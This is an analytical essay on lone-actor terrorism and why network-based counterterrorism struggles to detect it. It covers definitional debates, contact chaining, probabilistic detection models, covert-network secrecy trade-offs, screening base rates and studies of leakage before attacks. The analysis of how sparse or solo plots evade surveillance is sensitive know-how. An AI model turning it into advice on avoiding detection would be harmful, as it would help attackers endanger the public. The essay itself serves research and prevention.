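# Lone-actor terrorism and the limits of network-based preemption

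## Lone actors and the intelligence methods built for organizations

Lone-actor terrorism is political violence by a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction or direct help from a group. The attacker may adopt a movement's cause and enemies without joining it. Anarchists carried out such attacks as early as the late nineteenth century.

Counterterrorism after September 11, 2001, developed around the threat from organized groups. Such groups planned that day's attacks and bombed Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005. Intelligence services learned to find their members through their links with one another. Someone who plots alone has fewer links to trace, and Neumann (2026), in *The New Grey Zone*, dates the dominance of lone actors among European attacks to the late 2010s. Many officials and researchers have assumed that an attacker with no accomplices to talk to will avoid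 the "tripwires" that normally alert the authorities. How far that assumption holds is disputed, and part of the dispute is over who counts as alone.

### Who counts as a lone actor

The Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism (CLAT) project, a European study led by the London defense institute RUSI, needed a definition of lone-actor terrorism to test the tripwire assumption. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the threat or use of violence by "a single perpetrator (or small cell)" who wants to influence a wider audience and whose reasons are not purely personal or material. The perpetrator has no direct support in planning, preparing or executing the attack. No group or other person directs the decision to act, although others may have inspired it.

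The project broke this into six tests: violence, planned or carried out; one to three perpetrators; no direct support; no outside direction; a motive beyond personal gain; and a target that extends beyond the immediate victims. A case needed positive evidence on every point, so the researchers excluded any plot with an unknown number of participants. They searched 30 European countries for the years 2000 to 2014 and found 120 cases.

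The words "or small cell" are the most contested part of the definition. Ellis and colleagues deliberately kept it broad so that later users could exclude categories. Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues (2019), in *End of the Lone Wolf*, would exclude pairs and trios. They argue that once two people plan an attack together, they are subject to peer pressure and leader-follower dynamics, and the psychology is that of a group. If the question is detection, a simpler reason to exclude them is that people plotting together have to communicate, while a lone plotter does not.

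Whether researchers count pairs and trios as lone actors can also determine what they find. Spaaij and Hamm (2015), in *Key Issues and Research Agendas in Lone Wolf Terrorism*, examined a study by Sarah Teich that counted them and reported a dramatic rise in injuries from lone attacks. All the injuries in Teich's data for 2010 to 2013 came from the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, in which two brothers injured 264 people, so the rise disappears if the brothers are excluded.

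The second distinction is between attackers inspired by a group and those directed by one. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Pantucci, Ellis and Chaplais, 2015), the CLAT project's review of earlier research, uses the term "solo terrorists" for people who attack alone for operational reasons but on a group's instructions. Hamas has sent out single operatives for years. They look like lone actors when they attack, but they have received orders that an intelligence service could intercept. Most definitions of lone actors exclude them. Definitions differ more on people with old or loose ties to a group. Denmark's security service excludes anyone who has ever been in contact with one, while the Dutch institute COT includes former members if nobody else was involved in the attack itself.

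Real cases don't fit these distinctions neatly. Mohammed Merah, who shot soldiers and Jewish schoolchildren in France in 2012, carried out his attacks alone, but al-Qaeda had trained him and told him to commit crimes, and his brother helped him steal a scooter used in the attacks. Spaaij and Hamm favor a scheme by Randy Borum and colleagues that rates each attacker on three scales: how independently the person acted, how far the decisions were the person's own, and how clear the political motive was. Schuurman and colleagues likewise describe a continuum from truly alone to group-based, and place most so-called lone wolves nearer the group end than the label suggests because most had social ties to other extremists.

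Police stings also complicate the data on lone actors. Spaaij and Hamm found 15 American cases between 2001 and 2013, a quarter of all the lone-wolf cases after the September 11 attacks, in which the suspect was dealing with informants or undercover agents. In 2004, for example, a Tennessee man named Demetrius Crocker told an undercover agent posing as a fellow white supremacist that he wanted to attack the US Capitol. Spaaij and Hamm exclude such cases because the suspect believed he had a partner. Including them would also make lone actors look easier to catch than they are, because the authorities were involved in these plots almost from the start.

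### From "leaderless resistance" to "lone actor"

The modern idea of lone-actor terrorism came from people who wanted to avoid infiltration. Pantucci and colleagues trace its right-wing strand to the writings of Ulius Amoss and Louis Beam on "leaderless resistance". Beam, an American white supremacist, wrote when prosecutions, lawsuits and informants were breaking up far-right organizations. He proposed that individuals and small cells act on shared beliefs, without a central leadership that could give them orders or betray them.

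In the 1990s two other white supremacists narrowed this idea to individuals acting alone and spread the phrase "lone wolf". Tom Metzger led White Aryan Resistance, which a civil suit had badly damaged. Alex Curtis ran a magazine in San Diego and argued against formal membership and meetings because anyone could infiltrate them. He wanted propagandists to encourage attacks and unknown individuals to carry them out. In 1998 the FBI and the San Diego police opened an investigation of Curtis called Operation Lone Wolf, which helped establish the phrase in official language.

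Jihadists later adopted the same approach. The strategist Abu Musab al-Suri and the Yemen-based American cleric Anwar al-Awlaki promoted individual attacks, and the Islamic State then did so on a larger scale. Neumann describes the "lone mujahid" in this propaganda as a fighter without operational ties or detailed instructions, whose isolation proves his commitment. In December 2025, after the Bondi Beach attack in Australia, the Islamic State's weekly newsletter mocked Western governments for searching for the group's organization and leadership, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by the EU's police agency. The Islamic State also avoided claiming responsibility for attacks it had only inspired.

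One explanation for the spread of lone-actor attacks is that the authorities got better at breaking up networks, and extremist movements adapted by asking sympathizers to act alone. Denmark's security service has suggested that jihadists also hoped to confuse and overburden the agencies pursuing them. The other explanation is that the internet let people find an ideology, encouragement or advice without joining a physical group. Neumann regards the two explanations as broadly complementary, which seems right. To the extent that the first one holds, the growing share of lone attacks is partly a result of success against groups and is weaker evidence of growth in the total danger. Neumann adds that lone attacks kill fewer people on average than group attacks with explosives or several coordinated assailants.

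The American data are a reason for more caution about trends. Spaaij and Hamm counted 38 lone attackers who committed 171 attacks between 1940 and 2000. One of them, Theodore Kaczynski, carried out 16 bombings over 17 years. After 2001 there were more attackers, but they tended to strike only once, so the number of attacks did not rise.

Most researchers now write "lone actor" instead of "lone wolf", a label that extremists chose for themselves. Schuurman and colleagues object that "lone wolf" implies a cunning and lethality that few of these people have. A United Nations counterterrorism body prefers "terrorists acting alone". The terrorism scholar Jeffrey Kaplan has defended "lone wolf", arguing that anyone whose attack succeeds must have had some cunning. That is a fair point about successful attackers, but the term also covers the many who fail.

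### Finding plotters through their links

Network-based preemption means finding plotters through their connections to known suspects and acting before they strike. It begins with someone the authorities already have reason to watch, perhaps because a foreign service passed on a name or the person attended a training camp. Investigators then collect intelligence about that suspect. Examples in the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* (2009), a review by British parliamentarians with access to secret files, include reports from recruited agents, intercepted telephone calls and covert eavesdropping in a home. Travel and financial records show where the suspect has been and who has paid whom.

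The next step is contact chaining, which means listing the suspect's contacts and then those contacts' contacts. The NSA's *Transparency Report* (2016) describes how the American signals intelligence agency did this with telephone records under a law that took effect in November 2015. The government had to persuade a special court that there was "reasonable, articulable suspicion" tying a particular number to international terrorism. The agency then obtained from telephone companies the records of numbers in contact with that number (one-hop results) and of numbers in contact with those (two-hop results). In the agency's example, a suspect with a Washington number calls someone in Maryland, who calls a second person in Maryland. The second person's number is now on the list, even though that person has never spoken to the suspect. The agency could not obtain a third hop. The companies repeated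 the search periodically while the court order ran, for up to 180 days at a time, to pick up new contacts.

The records listed phone numbers and the times and durations of calls, but not names, locations or what the callers said. A chain of contacts built from such records yields candidates for investigation but doesn't show whether a contact is a co-conspirator or a relative. To find out, investigators need the content of conversations, surveillance, or an informant close enough to hear the plan. The last step is arrest, which is difficult to time because acting early may leave prosecutors with too little evidence, while waiting puts the public at risk.

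In Operation CREVICE, in 2003 and 2004, British police and MI5, the domestic security service, watched a group that was planning to set off a fertilizer bomb and arrested its members before they could. A court convicted five men in 2007. The operation also exposed a weakness in this method. The Independent reported that one of the main suspects, Omar Khyam, was under MI5 surveillance in the summer of 2003 when he contacted Mohammed Siddique Khan by mobile phone. Khan and another contact of the plotters, Shazad Tanweer, were two of the four men who bombed London's transport system on July 7, 2005, and killed 52 people.

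So contact chaining had led to two of the bombers well before the attack. But MI5 had classed Khan as a "desirable" target for investigation, below "essential", and the conversations traced to him and Tanweer had been about financial fraud, as RUSI's *Could 7/7 Have Been Prevented?* recounts. Investigators did not connect the sightings of the two men until after the bombings. Even against a cell, then, contact chaining could identify a future attacker without showing that he was a threat.

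The method nonetheless suited the organizations it was meant to target. Neumann recalls that twenty years ago most analysts assumed a terrorist attack was the work of several people with separate skills, such as finance, reconnaissance and bomb-making. People who divide up work like this have to talk and meet, and often have to travel and move money. A German case in the Europol report shows how many chances for detection this creates. Two men sent 200 euros through an intermediary to an Islamic State member in Iran. One of them then joined the group's Afghan-based branch, which told him to carry out an attack in Europe. The two planned to kill police officers in Stockholm and went to the Czech Republic to buy guns, but failed to get any. Almost every stage involved another person who knew something, or a payment or border crossing that could leave a record.

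In February 2025, a man stabbed passers-by in Austria and killed a 14-year-old boy. He had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State, but Europol reports that he radicalized himself online, quickly and without guidance. He had no commander whose phone could have led investigators to him. Attacks like his also cost very little, so they leave little financial trail.

Three other defenses do not depend on links between plotters. Hardening makes targets more difficult to attack, or attacks less deadly, whoever the attacker is. Tips come from people who notice worrying words or behavior and report them to the authorities. In behavioral threat assessment, assessors use a known person's conduct to judge whether that person is moving toward violence, and manage the case accordingly.

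### Attacks and arrests in Europe in 2025

EU member states reported 45 terrorist attacks to Europol for 2025, down from 58 in 2024. Attackers completed 22 of them, the authorities foiled 20, and three failed. Six people died. Arrests for terrorist offenses rose from 426 in 2023 to 449 in 2024 and 486 in 2025. Many of these arrests had no direct connection with a planned attack. The authorities arrested 347 jihadist suspects, 91 of them for propaganda and 53 for preparing an attack.

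Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. This share understates their role in violence against people, because 11 of the 22 were left-wing or anarchist attacks, mainly on buildings and vehicles. Those 11 attacks hurt nobody, and most of the perpetrators remain unknown. Lone actors carried out all nine completed jihadist attacks, and jihadist attacks accounted for five of the six deaths and 81 injuries.

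This helps explain some stronger statements. *Individualisation of terrorism makes threat more unpredictable* (2025), from the Dutch counterterrorism coordinator's office (NCTV), quotes the office's deputy head as saying that lone actors had carried out European attacks "almost exclusively" since 2020. Neumann makes a similar claim about major completed attacks in the EU for several years of this decade. Both claims are plausible for attacks meant to kill, but neither fits Europol's full count for 2025, which includes arson and bombs outside offices. When Europol describes attacks and plots together, it groups lone actors with "small, self-initiated cells", which blurs the distinction that matters most for detection.

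*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, September 2026), a review for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, analyzed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that the security services' threat assessments were much the same as a year earlier. The reports repeatedly mention simple attacks by lone actors and small cells who mobilize fast. These attacks are hardest to prevent through intelligence work when the attacker has had little earlier contact with the services, so there is no known suspect to start from.

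The services also worry about young people. Of the people arrested in 2025, 130 were 18 or younger, and the youngest was 12. Some come from online communities that celebrate violence without a coherent political aim, which officials call nihilistic violent extremism. The best known is "The Com", a loose collection of groups whose members often seek status above all. Investigators from nine countries found about 4,340 web addresses linked to it in June and July 2026. Bartjan Wegter, the EU's Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, calls it "violence for the sake of violence" in an Associated Press interview carried in Naharnet's *EU warns of chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (2026).

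An attack of that sort fits poorly with the CLAT definition, which requires an aim of influencing a wider audience. It may also be missing from the statistics, because member states record some of these acts as terrorism and others as ordinary crime. It is also awkward for services that organize their work by ideology. In February 2025 Italian police arrested a 15-year-old boy whom they suspected of belonging to a Satanist neo-Nazi group; he also had Islamic State propaganda. Yet he still had contact with others; according to Europol, he had joined another right-wing group that was allegedly planning an attack.

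## Why a plot of one escapes network analysis in theory

Network analysts draw a plot as a graph, with a dot for each person and a line between any two people who deal with each other. Contact chaining starts at one dot and follows the lines outward. If everyone has 40 contacts and none overlap, the chain takes in 40 people at the first hop, 1,600 at the second and 64,000 at the third. Web Policy's *MetaPhone* (2013), written when the NSA could still follow three hops, suggests that a widely cited figure of 2.5 million telephone numbers came from multiplying by 40 once more, because the agency could also see whom the people at the last hop had called. Real totals are lower because people's contacts overlap.

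Analysts who follow a chain of contacts will never reach a plotter who has no link to anyone in it, however many steps they take. Few people are that isolated. A lone plotter has relatives and a landlord, and a long enough chain would reach the plotter through one of them. But that chain would also include a large part of the population, and nothing in the pattern of links would distinguish the plotter from everyone else.

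### Counting links

A simple model shows how quickly a team's exposure grows with its size. Suppose that k plotters all talk to one another. Each has k − 1 partners, so there are k(k − 1)/2 links once each pair counts only once. Suppose also that the authorities have the same independent chance, p, of noticing each link, and that noticing one is enough to uncover the plot. They miss any given link with chance 1 − p. To miss the whole plot they have to miss every link, so the chance that they find it is:

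1 − (1 − p)^(k(k − 1)/2)

With p at 5%, the results are as follows.

| Plotters | Links | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% |

Doubling the team from five to ten more than quadruples the links. Better surveillance, meaning a higher p, raises the values in every row of the table except the first.

Insurers have used similar reasoning. "Too many terrorists can spoil the plot," said Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeler, in RMS's *Success of Terrorist Plots in U.S. is Dependent on Size* (2010). The percentages are only illustrations. *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism* (Chuang and D'Orsogna, 2019) reviews a different calculation for groups in which everyone knows everyone. In that calculation, detection is likely once a group has at least 1/(2p²) members, which is 200 people when p is 5%. Large groups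 are more exposed than small ones in both calculations, but the size at which detection becomes likely differs widely between them.

The table also leaves out everyone outside the plot. In slides reported by Canadian Underwriter, Woo stressed the risk that an external link would give a large team away, but a loner has external links too. Someone sells the plotter something, rents them a room or notices a change in their behavior. Suppose an attack takes ten such dealings, regardless of team size, and each has a 2% chance of alerting the authorities. The loner's chance of detection rises from zero to 18%. A team of five goes from 40% to 51%, and a team of ten from 90% to 92%. The loner is still the least likely to be detected, but the size of that advantage depends on how many dealings the attack needs and how odd they look to the other party.

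The model's weakest assumption is that the authorities notice each link independently. In practice, investigators who are watching one member are likely to see many of that person's links, but they may see none if they are watching nobody. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that they are already watching a team, and that they notice each link half the time if they are and never if they aren't. The average chance per link is still 5%, but a team of ten now has a 10% chance of detection, instead of the 90% it would have if each link were noticed independently. A team of five also has a 10% chance. Extra links add almost nothing to the chance of detection because it depends almost entirely on whether the authorities were already watching the team.

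Size still matters in this version, but now because any extra member may be someone the authorities already know. If each member has a one-in-ten chance of being on file, the chance that at least one of them is on file is 41% for a team of five and 65% for a team of ten. For a loner it is 10%, since loners can have records too. The authorities can also notice a link without understanding it, as MI5 did when it saw two of the July 7 bombers. So the zero in the first row of the table means only that nobody will catch a loner through accomplices.

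### Secrecy against efficiency

Plotters can reduce their exposure by talking less. In *Mapping Networks of Terrorist Cells*, Krebs (2002) used newspaper reports to map the ties that the 19 September 11 hijackers had formed by living, studying or training together. He found ties between only 27 of the 171 possible pairs. Some hijackers on the same flight had neither a direct tie nor a shared contact within the group. Osama bin Laden said on a videotape that "those who were trained to fly didn't know the others."

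In the link model, 27 links give a 75% chance of detection, compared with near certainty if all 19 people talk to one another. A group of 19 needs at least 18 links to stay connected, which at 5% per link still gives a 60% chance of detection. No arrangement of links can reduce a group's chance of detection to zero, as it is for a lone actor.

Sparse networks are slow to pass things on. Krebs calculated an average distance between hijackers of 4.75 steps, which fell to 2.79 when he added six temporary links from documented meetings, one of them in Las Vegas. (His own figures for the individual hijackers average about 3.5 and 2.6, so the gain may have been smaller.) The group therefore had to become more visible at times to get its work done, and Krebs thought it was most vulnerable to discovery then. The 19 hijackers also depended on accomplices who supplied money and skills but never boarded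 a plane, and adding them brought his map to 37 people.

Krebs mapped the hijackers' network after the attack, when their names were known. He thought doing so beforehand would be much harder, because old friendships from school or training camps can be inactive and look like weak ties. He advised starting with possible suspects and seeing whom they led to. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, believe this would have worked. The authorities already suspected two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone book. Other hijackers had shared apartments, credit cards and a frequent flyer number, so anyone who had one of the names could easily have seen the links.

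In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers model the tension between secrecy and efficiency by scoring each possible network on communication and secrecy, then looking for the network with the highest product of the two scores. For a network of n people, the communication score is n(n − 1) divided by the sum of the shortest distances from each member to every other. It equals 1 when everyone is in direct contact and falls as messages need more steps. The secrecy score is the average share of the network that stays hidden after the authorities identify one member.

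In the simplest version, the authorities are equally likely to identify any member, and each of that member's links then has some chance of exposing the person at the other end. With five people and a 20% chance, a network in which everyone talks to everyone else scores 0.64, while a star, with one person in the middle and no other links, scores 0.46. At 80%, the star scores 0.34 and the fully connected network 0.16. The two shapes tie at 50%, whatever the size of the group. If well-connected members are easier to spot, the person at the center of a star becomes a liability, and the best shapes look like rings, wheels or loosely joined cells.

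The model treats the number of members as fixed, so it doesn't cover whether a group should shrink. For one person, the communication score is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. A loner has no trade-off to make because there is nobody to coordinate with.

It is uncertain how far real groups behave like this. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe an analysis of the cells that attacked Madrid and five places in Southeast Asia, which found that all of them grew denser as the attack approached and did not seem to reorganize much for secrecy. One interpretation is that plotters who feel safe put their effort into the attack. An analysis by Morselli, cited in *Analyzing covert social network foundation behind terrorism disaster* (2007), suggests that groups with more time before their task choose more secure structures. The data behind all this work are poor. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) notes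 that researchers can rarely measure covert networks directly and have not studied the resulting biases well. An unrecorded tie looks the same on a map as one that never existed, so groups may look sparser, and lone actors more isolated, than they were.

### What a loner gives up

Acting alone is much safer, but people still plot in groups, partly because they can do more together. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* notes that lone attackers have to choose the target, gather the supplies, do the reconnaissance and carry out the attack themselves, while a group such as al-Qaeda can divide up the work. This difference is reflected in their weapons, since most attacks by organizations are bombings, while lone attackers mainly use guns. A lone attacker also has only one person's savings to spend and cannot be in two places at once, so no individual could have hijacked four aircraft in one morning.

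By the link model's rough estimate, a team of ten with a 5% chance of detection per link gets through only about one time in ten, so its attack would have to kill about ten times as many people as a loner's for the expected harm per plot to be equal. A team of five would have to kill about 1.7 times as many. War on the Rocks reports that Ramón Spaaij counted an average of 0.62 deaths per lone-actor attack, against 1.6 for all terrorist attacks in the countries he studied. Those averages omit plots that the authorities stopped, and groups should lose a larger share of their plots this way.

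The political scientist Brian Phillips tested a version of this argument. He reasoned that if groups are more capable but easier to catch, lone attackers should be deadlier only in countries with especially strong counterterrorism. *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (Phillips 2015) compared attacks in 15 developed countries from 1970 to 2010. Attacks by organizations were generally far more lethal, except in the United States, where lone attackers generally killed more people per attack. Phillips attributes this exception to American counterterrorism, which makes organized attacks hard to carry out.

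The result fits the theory but doesn't establish it. The exception is a single country, the United States, which differs from the other 14 in more than its security services. For example, guns, which lone attackers tend to use, are easier to get there. Deaths per attack also depend on what attackers want to do as well as what they can do. According to an article on an LSE blog, most terrorist attacks kill nobody, and some movements try to avoid killing. The 11 left-wing and anarchist attacks in the EU in 2025, which hurt no one, would lower the average of any category that included them. Even if Phillips is right, American loners need not be unusually capable, since they could rank first simply because the authorities had stopped the deadliest groups.

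### Screening everyone

If links cannot lead investigators to a lone plotter, they might try screening the whole population for signs of danger. But attackers are so rare that even a very accurate test would flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 100 of a country's 50 million adults are planning attacks, and a test better than anything likely to exist flags 90% of the attackers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity). It would find 90 attackers and miss ten. It would also flag 1% of the other 49,999,900 adults, or about 500,000 people, so only about one in 5,600 flagged people would be an attacker. For half the flagged people to be attackers, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than two in every million harmless people.

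The same test does far better on a smaller group. Suppose that friends, teachers and police officers have reported 100,000 people, and that all 100 attackers are among them. The test again finds 90 attackers, but with only about 1,000 false positives, so one flag in 12 is right. If only half of the attackers were reported, one flag in 23 is right, and the other 50 attackers are never tested. The improvement comes entirely from the people who did the reporting.

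Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Harper, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, made the best-known case against mass screening for terrorists. They support analysis that starts from a suspect and follows the links, but not "predictive data mining", which searches everyone's records for a statistical pattern. Predictive data mining works in marketing and in detecting credit card fraud. Fraud investigators have many thousands of known cases a year to learn from. Terrorist attacks are few, and each differs from the last in planning and execution, so Jonas and Harper conclude that there is no pattern to learn. Looking for anything unusual instead would flag harmless eccentrics, and terrorists could evade it by behaving normally.

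They add that mistakes do much more harm in counterterrorism than in marketing. More than 90% of the people a marketing model selects never buy anything, and the company loses perhaps a dollar on each. A wrong flag for terrorism wastes investigators' time and may subject an innocent person to intrusive surveillance. A test with 99% accuracy would flag about three million of nearly 300 million Americans.

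Their main example is a search by Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint. In the days after September 11, he searched American records for people who matched his idea of a terrorist, with religion and ethnicity among the main criteria. He produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper consider this a failure because over 99% of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had attacked and how.

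The example is less one-sided than they suggest. Five hijackers among 1,200 names is one in 240, compared with about one in 16 million for all 19 among 300 million Americans. A security service can investigate 1,200 people. Hindsight is the stronger objection. Asher chose his criteria after the attack, and nothing shows that they would have picked out the next group of attackers or seemed worth using a month earlier.

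Defenders of prediction reply that it can direct attention without deciding anyone's fate. Chatham House (2019) argues that if predictive methods do this accurately, they could reduce the number of people under invasive monitoring. It acknowledges that algorithms may be biased, that adversaries may deceive them, and that they can learn only from the data they have. Those data have grown, and Combating Terrorism Center's *Data, AI, and the Future of U.S. Counterterrorism* describes petabytes of material, including captured documents and propaganda. This material may help analysts understand organizations, but it only partly solves the problem of rare examples, because a large archive can still contain few people who attacked alone.

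A better reply is that services can screen in stages. If a second test were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, applying it to the 500,000 flagged people would leave 81 attackers and 5,000 others. A third such test would leave 73 attackers and 50 others. These figures depend on the tests being independent, an assumption also used in the link model. Someone flagged by one algorithm for their reading habits will probably be flagged by the next, so each further test removes fewer mistakes than this. A later stage can be independent only if it uses a new kind of information, such as what the person has said to a friend.

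Jonas and Harper recommend the alternative of "pulling the strings that connect bad guys to other plotters". This approach suits the September 11 attacks, on which they base their case, but it fails against a lone attacker because, as in the link model, there are no other plotters. Their argument does show that mass screening would not fill the gap.

### Investigators and time

Investigators can also use undercover agents and informants to search for plots. *Terror Queues* (Edward Kaplan, 2010) models this search with the mathematics of waiting lines. In the model, plots are the customers and agents are the staff who serve them. Because plots are hidden, agents must find them before they can intervene, and any plot not found in time ends in an attack.

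Kaplan's example has 100 new plots a year, each needing a year on average to mature, and 30 agents. An agent who finds a plot stays with it for an average of three months, until the authorities break it up, and cannot look for others in the meantime. Each free agent has a detection rate of 0.1 per year for each hidden plot. Write X for the number of undetected plots and Y for the number of busy agents. When the system settles down, two conditions hold:

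- Plots that start each year equal attacks plus interdictions: 100 = X + 4Y.
- Plots that agents find each year equal plots that they finish with: 0.1 × X × (30 − Y) = 4Y.

The solution is 40 undetected plots and 15 busy agents. The authorities stop 60 plots a year, and 40 end in attacks. The first row below is Kaplan's example, and the others come from changing one number in his equations.

| Agents | Average time a plot needs | Undetected plots at any moment | Share stopped |
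|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One year | 40 | 60% |
| 60 | One year | 20 | 80% |
| 30 | Six months | 26 | 48% |
| 30 | One month | 7 | 18% |

Doubling the number of agents does not double the number of plots stopped. Short plots are much harder to stop because agents have less time to find them. A count of hidden plots can also mislead, because in the last row only seven exist at any moment but 82 a year end in attacks.

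False leads make real plots even harder to find, because an agent following one is not looking for them. Kaplan illustrated this with suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007, when an average of 19 attacks a year succeeded and the authorities stopped another 66. The number of Israeli undercover teams is secret, so he assumed there were 50. He also assumed that one in ten of the cases they pursued was real. On those assumptions, about four teams are working on real plots at any time and 37 on false ones, which leaves nine to search for hidden plots. In the model, the false leads have the same effect as cutting each team's chance of finding a given hidden plot by about four-fifths. Without false leads, the model gives four or five successful attacks a year instead of 19.

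According to Kaplan's *The economics behind detecting terror plots*, the FBI had 2,398 agents on counterterrorism in 2004. If each agent cleared one person a day, 500,000 false positives from mass screening would occupy all of them for 208 working days.

The length of real plots therefore matters. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, used court records to date the beginnings and ends of 30 plots between September 2001 and June 2011. Prosecutors seldom know the day someone decided to attack, so he used the earliest and latest plausible start dates. For Nidal Hasan, who shot soldiers at Fort Hood in November 2009, these were December 2008 and the end of July 2009. Kaplan estimated that plots lasted 270 days on average and that 95% lasted between 33 and 750 days. About three plots started each year and lasted about three-quarters of a year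 on average, so roughly two were in progress at any time. Including five plots he could not date raised the estimate to between two and three. The count omits abandoned plots and ends in 2011, before European services began to report lone attackers who mobilize quickly.

Kaplan later changed an assumption that matters a great deal for such attackers. He reasoned that plotters do more as the attack approaches, and so give agents more to notice. He therefore made the chance of detection at each moment proportional to the chance that the attack happens at that moment, and found the American data consistent with this. Under this assumption, the share of plots that agents stop still depends on the number of agents but no longer on the length of the plot, because a hurried plotter does the same revealing things in less time. The authorities had stopped 28 of the 35 American plots, or 80%, which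 is four for every one that got through. Doubling the number of agents would raise this to eight for every one, or 89%, the figure in IIASA's *Modeling terrorism* (2014), but no number of agents would raise it to 100%.

Kaplan describes most of those plots as the work of individuals or small groups, so people acting alone or nearly alone were quite detectable. Undercover operatives had got close to some of them, including Hosam Smadi, who tried to bomb a Dallas skyscraper. A plotter who accepts help from a supposed comrade creates a link that investigators can use. The two versions of the model differ most over someone who decides to attack within days and takes a knife from the kitchen. In the earlier version, such a person is hard to catch because investigators have little time. The later version removes that disadvantage only if a quick attack takes as much preparation as a slow one, and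 an attack with a kitchen knife takes hardly any.

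## What attackers' life histories show about isolation and leakage

Lone plotters have no accomplices who could inform on them, but many reveal their plans to other people. Threat assessors call this leakage, which means telling a third party, intentionally or not, of an intent to do harm. *Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) describes a Maryland teenager who wrote a document outlining plans for two school shootings. He told someone he had been in the hospital with about the document, and that person told the police, who arrested the teenager in April 2024.

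Researchers use "leakage" for very different kinds of disclosure. An attacker may reveal a belief, such as support for the Islamic State, or an intent, such as a wish to kill. Some also reveal specifics, such as the target or the preparations. Belief alone is weak evidence of a coming attack, because far more people hold extreme views than act on them. Intent and specifics are stronger evidence, so a single leakage rate that covers all three can mislead.

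### What other people knew

*An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) summarizes the best-known figures, which come from a 2014 study of 119 lone actors by Gill, Horgan and Deckert. The sample included people who carried out attacks and people who only planned them. Others knew of the person's extremist ideology in 79% of cases. Family or friends knew of a specific intent to commit terrorism in 64%, and someone knew specifics of the preparation in 58%. On these figures, most lone actors had someone near them who could have reported a plot, not just extremist views.

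Schuurman and colleagues found similar results for belief and intent. Their project's dataset grew to 125 cases from Western Europe and North America between 1978 and 2015, which they consider close to all such cases. In the project's study of attack planning, 86% of lone actors told others of their convictions and 58% gave some indication of violent intent, in many cases months or years before the attack. Some posted a vague wish to "kill someone", while others made detailed threats against particular people or buildings. Only 26% of Schuurman's sample shared details of an attack, according to *Domestic Terrorism Offender Level Database Life Histories* (2025), a report by the American research organization CNA.

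*Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) found much less leakage among the CLAT project's 120 perpetrators, who were behind 98 plots. It counted any sign of extreme views or of an intent to act that reached a third party, and found one for 46% of the perpetrators. It divided the leakage into belief only (35%), some indication of intent (44%) and at least some details of the attack (21%). These shares add up to 100%, so they appear to describe only the perpetrators who leaked. If so, about 30% of all the perpetrators revealed intent or attack details, and about 10% revealed details.

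| Dataset | Beliefs | Intent | Specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | 79% | 64% | 58% |
| Schuurman and colleagues | 86% | 58% | 26% |
| CLAT | 46% (any leakage) | about 30% | about 10% |

The differences are too large to be due to chance. They are probably partly due to wording, since Gill and his co-authors asked what other people knew, however they had learned it, while the CLAT team asked what the perpetrator had given away. The CLAT team also relied on public information from 30 countries and recorded many entries as "unknown". Across the figures, specifics reach other people less often than beliefs do, but it remains unclear whether a typical lone actor tells anyone about the attack.

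The FBI's behavioral analysts published their own study in 2019. *Lone Offender*, a US Department of Justice summary of the study, describes a review of 52 lone-offender attacks in the United States between 1972 and 2015. The analysts could use the bureau's case files as well as police reports, academic research and the press, according to ASIS International, a security industry association. Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'* reports that in 25% of the cases at least one other person became aware of the offender's research, planning or preparation, and that in every case bystanders had at some point been concerned about the offender's behavior.

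The difference between 25% and 100% matters for prevention because concern can range from a colleague's unease to fear caused by a threat, and police can do little with most of it. John Wyman, who led the FBI unit responsible for the research, told reporters that there was "no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding who is a threat (UPI, 2019).

The FBI also found that 96% of the offenders produced writing or videos that they meant others to see, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report on Lone Offender Terrorism* (2019). But an attacker may want an audience only once it is too late to intervene. Before shooting at children through the windows of a Minneapolis church in August 2025, killing two, Robin Westman scheduled videos to appear online, according to CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11*. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* (Amman, Kupper and Meloy, 2026) reports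 that the gunman in Pittsburgh leaked his intent only in a post a minute before his attack.

CNA's database has the same problem. It covers 319 people who carried out domestic terrorist attacks in the United States from 2001 to 2020, alone or in groups, and excludes Islamist attackers. Its narrow measure of leakage counts warnings, threats, announcements and any use of social media before or during the attack, which would include livestreaming it. Even so, CNA reports that only 31.6% of the offenders meet this measure. The broad measure adds the use of extremist symbols and an obsessive interest in things like firearms or mass violence, which raises the share to 59.7%. A friend or a police officer could not tell from most of these added signs that an attack was coming.

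### How alone lone actors are

Some researchers use these life histories to argue that lone actors are not really alone. Schuurman and colleagues found that 78% of the lone actors they studied had encountered outside encouragement or justification for violence. In just under a third of cases, someone gave concrete help in preparing the attack. The researchers conclude that truly lone attackers are anomalies and that the "lone wolf" category should be abandoned. They consider Theodore Kaczynski and Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, famous exceptions and poor models for other lone actors.

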